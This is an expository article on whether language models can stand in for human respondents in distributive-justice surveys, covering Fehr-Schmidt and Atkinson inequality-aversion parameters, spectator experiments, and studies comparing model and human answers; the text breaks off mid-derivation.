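# Language models as simulated respondents in distributive-justice surveys

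## How people's views on fair distribution are measured

Distributive justice concerns how a group should share money, goods and burdens among its members. Philosophers argue about it from principles, while economists, sociologists and psychologists also measure what ordinary people think, using surveys and experiments in which participants divide real money. In the past few years, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some have proposed using the models' answers in place of people's. A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a human participant would. Judging one requires knowing how people answer, which depends a good deal on the survey or experiment used and on who takes part.

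### Why an allocating system needs a number

Suppose a school district lets an AI system assign tutoring hours. Each hour raises a struggling pupil's test score by two points or a strong pupil's by three. If the system maximises total points, the strong pupil gets every hour. If it counts each of the struggling pupil's points 1.6 times, the struggling pupil gets every hour instead, because 2 × 1.6 is more than 3. The 1.6 is a distributive parameter, a number in a decision rule that sets how much extra weight the worse-off receive.

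The weight exists even if nobody writes it down. A developer who tells the system to maximise total points has given everybody a weight of exactly one, possibly without noticing. The same goes for a system that maximises clicks or repaid loans. A vague instruction like "be fair" doesn't avoid this, because the system still has to give each hour to one pupil or the other. An observer could work out the weight the system was in effect using from enough consistent decisions.

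Some companies state a number for their inequality aversion, the willingness to give up some total benefit for a more equal distribution. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how the networking site LinkedIn checked whether each feature it tested made activity on the site more or less unequal. The formula includes inequality aversion as an explicit setting. Someone still has to choose that setting, and one obvious way is to ask people.

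### Games with money at stake

In the dictator game, one participant receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second participant, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second participant can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. If people cared only about their own money, the second participant would accept any offer above zero, and a first participant who knew this would offer almost nothing.

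In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), the economists Fehr and Schmidt reviewed ultimatum experiments from several countries and found that the vast majority of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the total. Almost nobody offered less than 20 percent, and responders often rejected low offers. In a later review of laboratory and field evidence, Fehr described purely self-interested people as a minority.

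To explain such behaviour Fehr and Schmidt wrote down a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much a player likes them. For a player who receives x while the other player receives y, it is

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x,\, 0) - \beta \max(x - y,\, 0)$$

The envy parameter α measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and the guilt parameter β measures how much she dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, meaning that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assumed that β is at least 0 and below 1, because a player with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead, which they thought implausible. A player with α = 4 would pay a dollar to destroy 1.25 dollars of a richer player's money.

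Two results follow with a little algebra. Take a pie of size 1 and an ultimatum offer s below one half. If the responder accepts, she has s, the proposer has 1 − s, and she is behind by 1 − 2s. If she refuses, both have zero and her utility is zero. So she accepts only if

$$s - \alpha(1 - 2s) \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \ge \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

With α = 0, the responder accepts any offer. With α = 1 she accepts only offers of at least a third of the total, and with α = 4 at least four ninths. Her threshold stays below one half however large α grows.

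Now the dictator. Suppose she keeps x, which is at least half. Then she is ahead by 2x − 1, and her utility is

$$x - \beta(2x - 1) = \beta + (1 - 2\beta)\,x$$

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) rewrites the utility of a player who is ahead as (1 − β)x + βy, where x is her own payoff and y is the other player's. If β is below 0.5, her own dollar counts for more than the other player's, so she keeps everything. If β exceeds 0.5, the other player's dollar counts for more, so she gives money away until the split is equal. She stops there because giving more would make her the poorer one, and both envy and her own loss would lower her utility.

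*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean envy parameter (α) of 0.467 and a mean guilt parameter (β) of 0.331. Under the model, a responder with the mean α refuses any offer below about 24 percent of the pie, which fits the ultimatum data rather well. The model also predicts that a dictator with the mean β keeps everything.

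Using a population's average β can give the wrong prediction. If a third of dictators had β = 0.9 and the rest had β = 0.05, the mean would be about 0.33 and a third of them would split equally, whereas none would if every dictator had β = 0.33. The formula also allows a dictator to firmly prefer giving nothing or half, but not a quarter. Fehr and Schmidt conceded that explaining some dictators' behaviour requires a nonlinear guilt term.

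The estimates also vary strongly with the experimental task and the participants, as Nunnari reported in an earlier edition of the meta-analysis. In the experiment in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 68 percent of the people making choices had a guilt parameter above their envy parameter, which reverses the usual order. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that dictators leave significantly more to the other person when they divide losses, such as lost money, lost time or physical discomfort, than when they divide gains. A researcher who fits α and β to a language model's choices and compares them with human values therefore has to choose which human values to use.

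### Dividing money between other people

A dictator or responder always has a stake in the split, and the Fehr-Schmidt formula likewise describes a player who compares her own payoff with other people's and doesn't mind inequality among the others. An AI system that assigns tutoring hours isn't competing for them, so its closer human counterpart is the impartial spectator, a participant who divides money between other people and has no stake in the result.

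*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard design. Pairs of online workers spend five minutes translating short words into number codes. One worker in each pair wins 6 dollars and the other gets nothing. A coin flip picks the winner in the luck condition, and the worker who completed more codes wins in the performance condition. A third person, the spectator, learns which rule applied and who won, then moves as much of the prize as she likes to the loser, knowing that the experimenters will pay out one of her decisions. In a further condition, a coin flip again picks the winner, but each dollar the spectator takes away gives the loser only 50 cents.

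Researchers classify spectators by how they divide pay when luck decides the winner and when performance does. Egalitarians equalise pay in both conditions, and libertarians leave the winner's prize alone in both. Meritocrats equalise pay when luck decides the winner but let the better performer keep more. In many studies, though, each spectator makes only one choice, so researchers cannot identify an individual's type and can only estimate each type's share of the group. They estimate the share of meritocrats by subtracting the share of spectators who favour the winner under luck from the share who do so under performance.

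Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, had every spectator decide both cases, which let them classify individuals. Of 1,975 Americans, 49.7 percent were meritocrats, 11.9 percent egalitarians and 5.3 percent libertarians, and the remaining third fitted no type. They then compared each person's type with the same person's answers to attitude items, which are survey questions about policies such as universal health care. Egalitarians supported redistribution more than libertarians did, by 0.88 standard deviations, compared with a gap of 0.46 between the highest and lowest income brackets.

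They also found that meritocrats who attributed economic inequality to luck supported redistribution as much as egalitarians did, while meritocrats who attributed it to merit opposed it at least as much as libertarians did. This is a problem for anyone who relies on attitude items alone, because a "yes" to higher benefits can come from someone who objects to all inequality or from someone who only thinks that today's rich were lucky. A simulated respondent could therefore give the right answer to the policy question based on the wrong principle, and then give a wrong answer when the facts of the case changed.

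Fair-division questionnaires sit somewhere between the games and the attitude items. Gilgen and Zangger (2025), in *From principles to practice*, asked people in a representative Swiss survey to divide a fixed salary sum among three imaginary hospital employees, while varying the employees' characteristics experimentally. Older surveys of this kind mostly asked people to rate whether a described person's pay was fair. With a fixed sum, more for the nurse means less for somebody else. Occupation and dedication to the job moved the salaries most, and having dependent children also counted. But respondents also discriminated against women and ethnic minority men. A simulated respondent that copied these answers faithfully would copy that too, so closeness to human data isn't automatically a virtue. (Other questionnaires have people divide separate items among recipients who value them differently,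 a task researchers have also given to language models.)

### The Atkinson parameter

For comparisons across a whole society, economists often use a measure that Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970. It rests on a simple question: what income, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the unequal incomes people actually have? For n people with incomes y₁ to yₙ, this equally distributed equivalent is

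$$y_e = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

The Atkinson parameter ε represents how averse someone is to inequality. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary average, so only the total matters. When ε = 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it.

Suppose two people have incomes of 10,000 and 40,000, for an average of 25,000. At an inequality aversion of ε = 1, the equally distributed equivalent income is the square root of 10,000 × 40,000, or 20,000. Someone with this aversion would give up 20 percent of the total income to have the rest shared equally. At ε = 2, the equivalent is 2 / (1/10,000 + 1/40,000), or 16,000, so they would give up 36 percent.

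ε also sets the weight of an extra dollar, which is proportional to income raised to the power −ε. The richer person here has four times the income, so the poorer person's extra dollar counts 4 times as much at ε = 1 and 4² = 16 times as much at ε = 2. These ratios determine how much of a small transfer from rich to poor can be lost before the transfer stops being worthwhile.

| ε | Equally distributed equivalent | Weight of the poorer person's extra dollar | Least that must arrive per dollar taken |
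|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 1 | 100 cents |
| 0.5 | 22,500 | 2 | 50 cents |
| 1 | 20,000 | 4 | 25 cents |
| 2 | 16,000 | 16 | about 6 cents |

As ε grows without limit, the rule turns into maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person is best off.

LinkedIn used this formula with visits to the site in place of incomes. To find a decision-maker's ε, Saint-Jacques and colleagues recommend a choice experiment. For example, the decision-maker might be told that a company expects a million visits a week, 95 percent of them from the more active half of its users. The company's engineers can reduce that half's share to 70 percent, but total visits will fall. The decision-maker then gives the lowest total they would accept. By the formula, someone who would accept no fewer than 900,000 visits has an ε of about 0.22. Someone with ε = 1 should accept as few as about 476,000, though I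 suspect few chief executives would.

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 people in the United Kingdom a more direct question: if raising someone from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction is worth 100, how much is each higher step worth? The median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. Together, the answers imply an ε of 0.48, which Layard and Oparina call α, though it has nothing to do with envy.

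Layard and Oparina point out that the published estimates for income fall into two groups. Studies that ask whether to take money from a richer person and pass part of it to a poorer one usually find values between 0.1 and 0.5. Studies that ask people to choose between imaginary societies, one richer and one more equal, find values from 1 to over 3. In the two-person example, the poorer person's dollar would count between 1.15 and 2 times as much on the first kind of question, and between 4 and 64 times as much on the second. Different samples can't fully explain the gap, because Layard and Oparina cite the same 2010 study, by Pirttilä and Uusitalo, for both groups.

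Estimates also vary with how well respondents understand the questions. In the British survey, 21 percent of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all. Their ε was −0.10, which slightly favours helping people who are already satisfied. Among respondents who found the questions completely clear, ε was 0.61. The headline figure of 0.48 includes both groups and everyone in between.

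### Whose answer counts as the human answer

Results depend on who takes part, even when the instrument is the same. Preuss and colleagues ran their spectator experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University in 2023 and 2024, and compared them with four samples meant to represent the United States. Almås and colleagues collected the first sample in 2014, and Cohn and colleagues collected the second in 2016–17. The third came from Harrs and Sterba, and the fourth from the New York Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Expectations in 2021. The table gives the estimated shares in percent, all from designs in which each spectator makes one choice.

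| Sample | Egalitarians | Libertarians | Meritocrats | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 9.9 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 44.3 |
| Almås and colleagues | 15.3 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 17.7 |
| Cohn and colleagues | 17.5 | 12.8 | 60.3 | 9.4 |
| Survey of Consumer Expectations | 8.6 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 15.0 |
| Harrs and Sterba | 14.6 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 31.5 |

Unusually few of the MBA students are meritocrats, and many fit no type. Many of these unclassified students redistributed more money after a coin flip than after a contest, but still left the coin-flip winner with more than the loser.

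Preuss and colleagues also computed the Gini coefficient of each final split, which for two people is the difference between their pay divided by their total pay. It runs from 0, when both get the same, to 1, when one gets everything. The students' splits had a Gini of 0.43 after a coin flip and 0.61 after a contest, compared with pooled American figures of 0.29 and 0.57. When redistribution wasted half the money, the students' Gini rose by 0.21. In the 2014 sample, the only one of the four with the same condition, it rose by 0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

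The students' coin-flip figure differs significantly from only two of the four American samples, and the cost comparison rests on a single twelve-year-old survey. The share of libertarians also ranges from 9 to 40 percent across the American samples. Still, a developer who set a system's tolerance for waste by asking business students would get a very different system from one who asked the public. A language model that "matches humans" may match the students, the public, or neither.

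### Making a simulated respondent, and checking it

To simulate a respondent, a researcher first gives the model a persona prompt, which describes the person it should answer as, such as a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who has a household income of $60,000 and usually votes Republican. The details may come from a real participant's survey record or from census proportions. The researcher then asks the question, ideally with the same wording and options that human participants saw. For the spectator experiment, the researcher describes the two workers, the rule that picked the winner and the possible transfers.

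The model then generates an answer by computing a probability for each possible next fragment of text and drawing one, so the same prompt may produce a transfer of 3 dollars on one run and 2 dollars on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the draws depart from the most likely answer. The researcher runs the prompt many times and tabulates the answers.

A hundred draws from the nurse's prompt show how the model's answers vary for that one persona, so they shouldn't be counted as a hundred different nurses. To imitate a population, the researcher also has to vary the personas, in proportions that match that population. A study with "1,000 simulated respondents" might have used a thousand personas with one draw each, one persona with a thousand draws, or no persona at all.

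A model's answers can agree with human data on the average, on the spread (how much answers differ between respondents), on the differences between subgroups, or on individual answers. A model can match one of these and miss the others. If half of the human spectators give the losing worker 3 dollars and the other half give nothing, a model that transfers 1.50 dollars every time matches the average exactly but matches no individual answer. In real data, too, the average can be far from the typical answer. Across the four American samples, the average Gini after a coin flip was 0.30, but the median was only 0.05, because most spectators came close to equalising and a minority left large gaps.

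Suppose the model does better, and half of its simulated spectators give 3 dollars and half give nothing, so the average and the spread both match the human data. If the generous humans were mostly poor and the generous personas were mostly rich, the subgroup differences would still be reversed. This error would not appear in the totals, but it would matter to anyone comparing MBA students with the general public.

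Individual answers are the hardest to match. If the real answers were shuffled at random within each subgroup, the average, spread and subgroup differences would stay exactly the same, but hardly anyone would reliably be paired with their own answer. Testing for individual matches therefore requires building each persona from a particular person's record and comparing the model's answer with that person's. Because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, the fair benchmark is how well each person's first answer predicts their second, rather than perfect agreement.

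## The case for asking models in place of people

Surveys of people are slow and cost money. The spectator experiment with Cornell MBA students, for example, ran across 2023 and 2024. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran four experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3 in minutes, for about 50 dollars in total. At that price, a researcher can also ask the same question in a thousand different wordings, which is more than any human participant would answer.

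Horton argues that language models' answers can be informative about people because of how companies build the models. They train a model on a huge body of human writing, much of which consists of people discussing how to bargain, what to buy, or what to do when prices rise. Then they train it further to respond to a prompt roughly as a person would. Horton concludes that a language model is an implicit computational model of humans. He calls it *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. An economist can give *Homo silicus* the money, information and preferences she would give *Homo economicus*, but she writes them into a prompt and runs the model instead of deducing what the agent will do. She can first try the method on experiments whose human results she already knows.

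### Choosing between two splits

The experiments closest to distributive justice come from a 2002 study by the economists Charness and Rabin. In each game, a participant picks one of two fixed splits between herself and another person. In one game, 31 percent of the human participants chose 400 each over 400 for themselves and 750 for the other person. In another, every participant chose 200 for themselves and 800 for the other person over nothing for either.

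The Fehr-Schmidt formula, with average parameter values, mispredicts people's choices in both games. In the first, a player with any envy (α above zero) should choose the equal split, because 400 − 350α is then below 400. In the second, she should prefer nothing for both players if α exceeds one third, because 200 − 600α is then below zero. The mean α in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is 0.467, so the formula predicts that she would choose nothing for both, but nobody did. A language model that matched the human choices would therefore predict them better than the formula does with a published parameter.

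Horton gave six games of this kind to four versions of GPT-3, first without any stated preference and then with one of three instructions: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players", or "You only care about your own payoff". Only text-davinci-003, the most capable version, changed its choices in response to the instructions. With the fairness instruction, it picked the split with the smaller gap in every game except one, where it chose an 800 and 200 split over nothing for both players. With the efficiency instruction, it always maximised the total. With the selfish instruction, it took the larger payoff for itself, and where its own payoff was 400 either way, it chose the option that gave the other player 750.

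Without an instruction, text-davinci-003 also picked the largest total. The three smaller versions chose the first-listed option almost regardless of the prompt, and Horton couldn't tell whether this reflected selfishness or the order of the options. He also noted that people playing the same game disagree with one another, but the model's choices didn't vary until he gave it different preferences.

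In February 2026, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023, revised 2026) published a revision under the same title. They ran each game 100 times on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek, which mostly date from 2024. Instructions still moved the choices in the expected direction. Without instructions, some models maximised the total payoff while others tended to be selfish, and their choices differed from those of human participants. The 2023 finding that an uninstructed model acts like a planner maximising total payoffs was therefore specific to text-davinci-003, and any work that relied on it would have had to be redone for the next model.

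The Charness-Rabin study is well known and was almost certainly in the training data of all these models. Proponents find the mismatch reassuring, because a model repeating memorized results would have matched the study. Horton checked for memorization in 2023 by asking text-davinci-003 what share of participants chose the first option in four of the games. Its answers were 59, 57, 43 and 16 percent, and the true figures are 31, 78, 100 and 52. But the mismatch also counts against using the models without adjustment, because it's hard to see why anyone should trust them on a new fairness game if they can't reproduce human choices in a simple, much-cited one.

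The success with instructions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Maximising the total in a game with two options takes only addition, so the result shows that the model can apply a rule, but not how many people hold it. Horton and his co-authors did find that a mixture of instructed agents, fitted to these games, predicted people's behaviour in more complicated games much better than uninstructed models did, but they think it is too early to conclude that people really are such mixtures.

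### The price of a snow shovel

In 1986, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked people about a hardware store that sells snow shovels for 15 dollars and raises the price to 20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82 percent called this unfair or very unfair. Horton put the scenario to a language model, using persona prompts to assign it political views from socialist to libertarian, and varied the new price from 16 to 100 dollars.

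In the 2023 version, which used text-davinci-003, moderate and libertarian personas accepted the 20-dollar shovel and no persona accepted the 40-dollar one. Conservative personas objected to every price, even 16 dollars. The revision used GPT-4, with 100 answers for each of 24 combinations of price and politics. Its conservative personas were more lenient than the moderates, and only a few objected even to a 100-dollar shovel. The conservative personas' opinion on price gouging therefore roughly reversed from one model to the other. Kahneman and his co-authors didn't report their participants' politics, so their data can't show which version was closer to real conservatives.

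GPT-4's answers depended far more on the persona's politics than on the price. In Horton and colleagues' regressions, politics alone accounts for 80 percent of the variation in the ratings, and price alone for 4 percent. Raising the new price from 16 to 100 dollars lowers the rating by about half a point on a four-point scale, while replacing a libertarian with a socialist lowers it by 2.3 points. The result therefore depends largely on how many socialists and libertarians the researcher chooses to simulate. Horton and colleagues suggest that the original participants, from Toronto and Vancouver, may have leaned left, which would fit the simulated answers, but admit they can't know.

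They also tested whether the pattern held under different wording by translating the prompt into ten languages and having GPT-4 write ten alternative versions of the question. It mostly held, but in the translated versions liberal personas went from clearly stricter than moderates to slightly more lenient.

### How proponents answer the obvious doubts

Horton argues that a language model works more like a random number generator than like an average, in reply to the common worry that a model trained on everything people write can only return a bland average of it. A model trained on millions of random draws between 0 and 1 would return numbers from across the whole range rather than 0.5 every time. This fairly describes what prediction training aims at, but the results of the shovel experiment don't fit it very well. In about half of the 24 combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100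 times.

Economists also tend to distrust what people say and look instead at what they do, and a language model learns only from text. But Horton points out that the text includes records of actual purchases, as well as what he calls stage whispers, in which people explain how they would really handle a negotiation.

People who write on the internet aren't a random sample of humanity, but Horton argues that economists seldom need one. Demand curves slope downward for nearly everyone, and economists mostly want the direction of an effect, not its exact size. This argument works for demand curves but less well for fairness, since the MBA students reacted strongly to waste and the 2014 public sample barely did. It also doesn't support using models' answers to estimate a distributive parameter, because a parameter is the kind of precise level that Horton says economists can usually do without.

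Horton and colleagues' more considered view is that a simulation resembles economic theory more than it resembles data. They compare it with the formula that Charness and Rabin fitted to their participants' choices:

$$U_B = (\rho r + \sigma s)\,\pi_A + (1 - \rho r - \sigma s)\,\pi_B$$

Here π_A and π_B are the two players' payoffs, r is 1 when player B has at least as much as player A and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 when B has at most as much as A and 0 otherwise. This is the two-player Fehr-Schmidt formula with different letters, where ρ is the guilt parameter and σ is minus the envy parameter. Here σ can also be positive, which means B can want a richer player to have even more, as most people in the 400-or-750 game apparently did.

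If Charness and Rabin learned that half of their participants were friends, or wanted to add a third player, they would have to write a new formula and estimate it again, because the current one accounts for neither. With a language model, they could add a sentence to the prompt. The result would be a prediction, and Horton and colleagues say that such results still need confirmation from real people.

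Their paper hasn't gone through peer review. They disclose that Horton advises Anthropic and that all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which hosts the code for their simulations.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The tests with six games and a shovel were small. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) published a far larger one, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, in *Nature* in July. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the experimental materials and profiles of invented participants, including age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology. The researchers then compared the simulated answers between conditions, as they would with people.

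GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain it. The published abstract gives no figure, but the team's earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. On 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

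The correlation between GPT-4's predicted treatment effects and the measured ones is the best evidence that simulated respondents carry real information about people. But a treatment effect is a difference between two groups' averages, so errors common to both groups cancel. If every simulated spectator gave the losing worker a dollar too much in both the luck and performance conditions, the predicted effect would still be exactly right. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so a model that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* in the German newspaper taz. Human forecasters overestimate in the same way, so GPT-4 is a respectable forecaster, but its estimates are still too large.

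*The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, as the effect of waste depended on who was dividing the money. Results also depend on the model's generation. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

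### Choosing between two lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from May, uses a more recent model. The researchers wrote short life stories, each covering a fictional person's work, family, income and age at death, and asked people which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. About 2,900 Americans made nearly 30,000 choices in 2025. The researchers then gave the same pairs to a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026, telling it only that it was an adult American. They did this before publishing the human results, so the model couldn't have read them.

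GPT-5.4's choices predict a stranger's choices better than another stranger's do. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices had a correlation of 0.33 with people's when it answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, so it agreed with a given person about two-thirds of the time.

The model also reproduced some of the trade-offs people make. When it answered without reasoning first, the amount of income it traded for a longer life, or for less hardship at work, was within 50 percent of the human figure. Reasoning first improved its predictions of people's choices, but its errors on these valuations grew to between 50 and 150 percent. However, the order of the stories affected the direct answers about five times as much as it affected people's answers, and in the opposite direction.

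The experiment concerned only people's own lives. Nobody in it gave up anything for anyone else, so the results can't show how well GPT-5.4 would recover the weight people give to those who are worse off.

### Why a good guess can hide the spread

It may seem that a model which predicts people better than people do must have captured the population. In fact a predictor with no spread at all can win this contest. Suppose a share p of people, more than half, prefer story A to story B. Score each predictor by how often it agrees with a randomly chosen person minus how often it disagrees, which in this experiment equals the correlation. A machine that always answers A scores

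$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

Another randomly chosen person agrees when both choose A or both choose B, and scores

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 - 2p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

Since 2p − 1 lies between 0 and 1, its square is smaller, and the machine wins unless everybody agrees. In an average pair from the life-story experiment, 71 percent of people chose the more popular story. Always naming that story would score 0.42, while another person would score about 0.18. (The measured human figure is slightly higher because some pairs were more lopsided than others.)

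Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random 30 percent of the time and that, apart from this noise, about 20 percent truly preferred the less popular story. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it did so as if at random only 9 percent of the time and otherwise seemed to follow the majority in most pairs. By these estimates, asking the model about a typical pair 1,000 times would produce about 956 answers for one story and 44 for the other, while 1,000 people would split about 710 to 290. The model predicts so well partly because its answers leave out most of this minority.

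Abdel Haq and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't testing whether the model mimics the distribution of human answers. They did try telling GPT-5.4 more about each respondent, but it made no meaningful difference. The added details were age, gender, marital status and number of children, either alone or combined with eight answers about attitudes to things like risk, work and altruism. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) likewise reports that "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular individuals, don't yet replicate those individuals' views.

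Minority views can matter a great deal for a distributive parameter. If 80 percent of people would accept some loss of total income for more equality and 20 percent would accept none, a model that always gives the majority answer leaves no sign of the second group or of any disagreement.

### Pilots, polls and parameters

Most proponents want simulated respondents for pilots, the trial runs before a real study. Horton calls this the most obvious use. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested it with their archive, and Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest having a model screen survey materials and pick out the attributes worth varying. Mistakes do fairly little harm here, because people answer the real survey afterwards, but a researcher who drops a question because the model showed no effect will never find out whether people would have shown one. Overestimated effects also mislead anyone deciding how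 many participants to recruit. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who relies on an estimate twice the true effect will recruit a quarter of the people she needs.

Estimating public opinion is a more demanding use of a model, because the simulated answers are themselves the result. In the best-known proposal, *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and co-authors gave GPT-3 the demographic characteristics of survey participants and reported that its answers matched the patterns in real data. They argued that one model can take on many personas, so a researcher can assemble a sample from it. Researchers now call this silicon sampling. A 2026 preprint, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, judges it unreliable as a replacement for human subjects.

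Other proponents would use models where researchers can't survey people. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had in mind experiments that would be impractical or unethical with people. Abdel Haq and colleagues mention historical populations and communities without internet access. They also write that checks against human data give a model's answers their credibility, but nobody can run those checks for these groups. Horton and colleagues take the stricter view that unbiased estimates require at least some representative human data.

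None of these proponents, in the work described here, goes so far as to argue for using simulated answers to set an AI system's distributive parameter. Horton and colleagues offer simulation as an indirect way to study humans. Ashokkumar and colleagues' abstract lists pilot testing, choosing interventions and flagging effects that need replication as uses. Abdel Haq and colleagues come closest, since they introduce life preferences as an input to policies such as speed limits and environmental standards, but they present the model as a complement to human surveys.

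A developer could still use a model in place of people, even if no one recommends it. Suppose she needs an Atkinson parameter, ε, for the tutoring system. She could put Layard and Oparina's published questions to 2,000 personas in census proportions, run the prompts in an afternoon and enter the resulting ε. She needs a value for ε, so knowing only the direction of an effect would not help her. If the model exaggerated inequality aversion enough to turn an ε of 0.5 into 1, the relative weight on a pupil with a quarter of another's advantages would double. No human study would follow to catch the error, as it would after a pilot. taz reports that the sociologist Josef Brüderl, commenting on the *Nature* paper to the Science Media Center, feared a degenerative process in which synthetic data produce results that feed into the next round of synthetic data.

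## The case for treating a model as an impartial judge

Researchers write persona prompts to make a model answer as a particular kind of person. On another view, a model's answer is most valuable when it represents no one in particular, because people who judge how to share money usually have a stake in the rules. A well-paid respondent will pay the tax in question, and a poor one will receive the benefit. A language model pays no tax and has no children in the school district, so it looks like an ideal impartial spectator. Its answer would then count as evidence about what is fair, regardless of what any particular group of people thinks.

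### The view from everywhere

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, develops this idea by contrast with John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion. Nobody behind the veil can choose rules to benefit herself, because she doesn't know which rules would do so. Critics replied that real people can't reason this way. A wealthy woman who tries still has a lifetime of being wealthy to draw on, and someone who sets aside her race may also set aside what she knows about racism.

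Neuman thinks a language model might reach impartiality by combining many identities, rather than by setting them aside as Rawls proposes. Its training text contains the arguments of rich and poor, employers and workers, and the model itself is none of these people. Neuman calls this the "view from everywhere", after the philosopher Thomas Nagel's term for the detached standpoint, "the view from nowhere". Neuman offers it as a hypothesis to test and doesn't claim that models have found the truth about justice.

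Suppose a model with no persona prompt recommends giving the tutoring hours to the struggling pupil. Neuman lists four mechanisms that could produce this answer. The model might apply a principle like Rawls's, considering who is worst off but disregarding their identity. It might produce a statistical compromise among the positions in its training text. It might repeat the outlook of the people who write most of that text, who tend to be educated, English-speaking professionals such as lawyers, academics and journalists. Or the developer's later training, which rewards language about fairness and avoiding harm, might have taught it to favor answers that sound equitable. Any of these mechanisms could produce the same written answer, so Neuman proposes testing what a model chooses when the facts change.

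One test gives the model the same dilemma with no identity, then with an assigned identity such as employer or worker, and then behind a veil of ignorance. If the model reasons as Rawls did, the assigned identity should hardly matter. A second test replaces familiar groups with invented ones, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and states each group's size, income and health. If the model's decision changes when the researcher restores familiar names but keeps the numbers, the model is reacting to the names. A researcher could also describe a society whose historically dominant group is now the poorest, and see whether the model still favors the group that usually gets sympathy. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would show whether post-training produced the tendency to favor the worst-off.

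These tests are good at catching inconsistency, but a model could pass most of them and still have the wrong distributive parameter. For example, a model that always maximised the total would treat Orins and Belans exactly alike. Neuman adds that the model should refuse to impose severe losses on a small, badly-off group for a modest gain in the total, but that requirement favours Rawls over his utilitarian opponents, who are just as impartial. The tests also can't easily distinguish a compromise among all writers from the outlook of the most prolific ones, because doing so would require detailed knowledge of the training text.

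In the abstract, Neuman announces data comparing people, base models and post-trained models on classic moral dilemmas, but the paper is still a draft and contains no such data and no methods or results section. However, other researchers have put models behind a version of Rawls's veil of ignorance.

### Why a veil doesn't supply the number

Even a perfect veil of ignorance does not settle which principle of distribution to choose. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of becoming anyone in a society, and concluded that she would pick the society with the highest average utility. Rawls, from a similar starting point, concluded that she would protect the worst-off (the maximin rule). In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) attribute the difference to Rawls's assumption that people are highly averse to risk and Harsanyi's assumption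 that they are neutral towards it.

Suppose half the people in one society earn $100,000 and half earn $10,000, while everyone in another earns $40,000. The unequal society has the higher average, $55,000 against $40,000, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers it if an extra dollar is worth the same to her at any income. Rawls's chooser compares the lowest incomes, $10,000 and $40,000, and prefers the equal society. Neither chooser is favouring herself, because neither knows who she will be.

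Most people fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a chooser's utility from an income y is

$$u(y) = \frac{y^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

with the logarithm of y in its place when ε = 1. Here ε measures how much she dislikes risk. With an equal chance of being any of n people, she values a society as highly as a certain income y_e that satisfies

$$u(y_e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(y_i)$$

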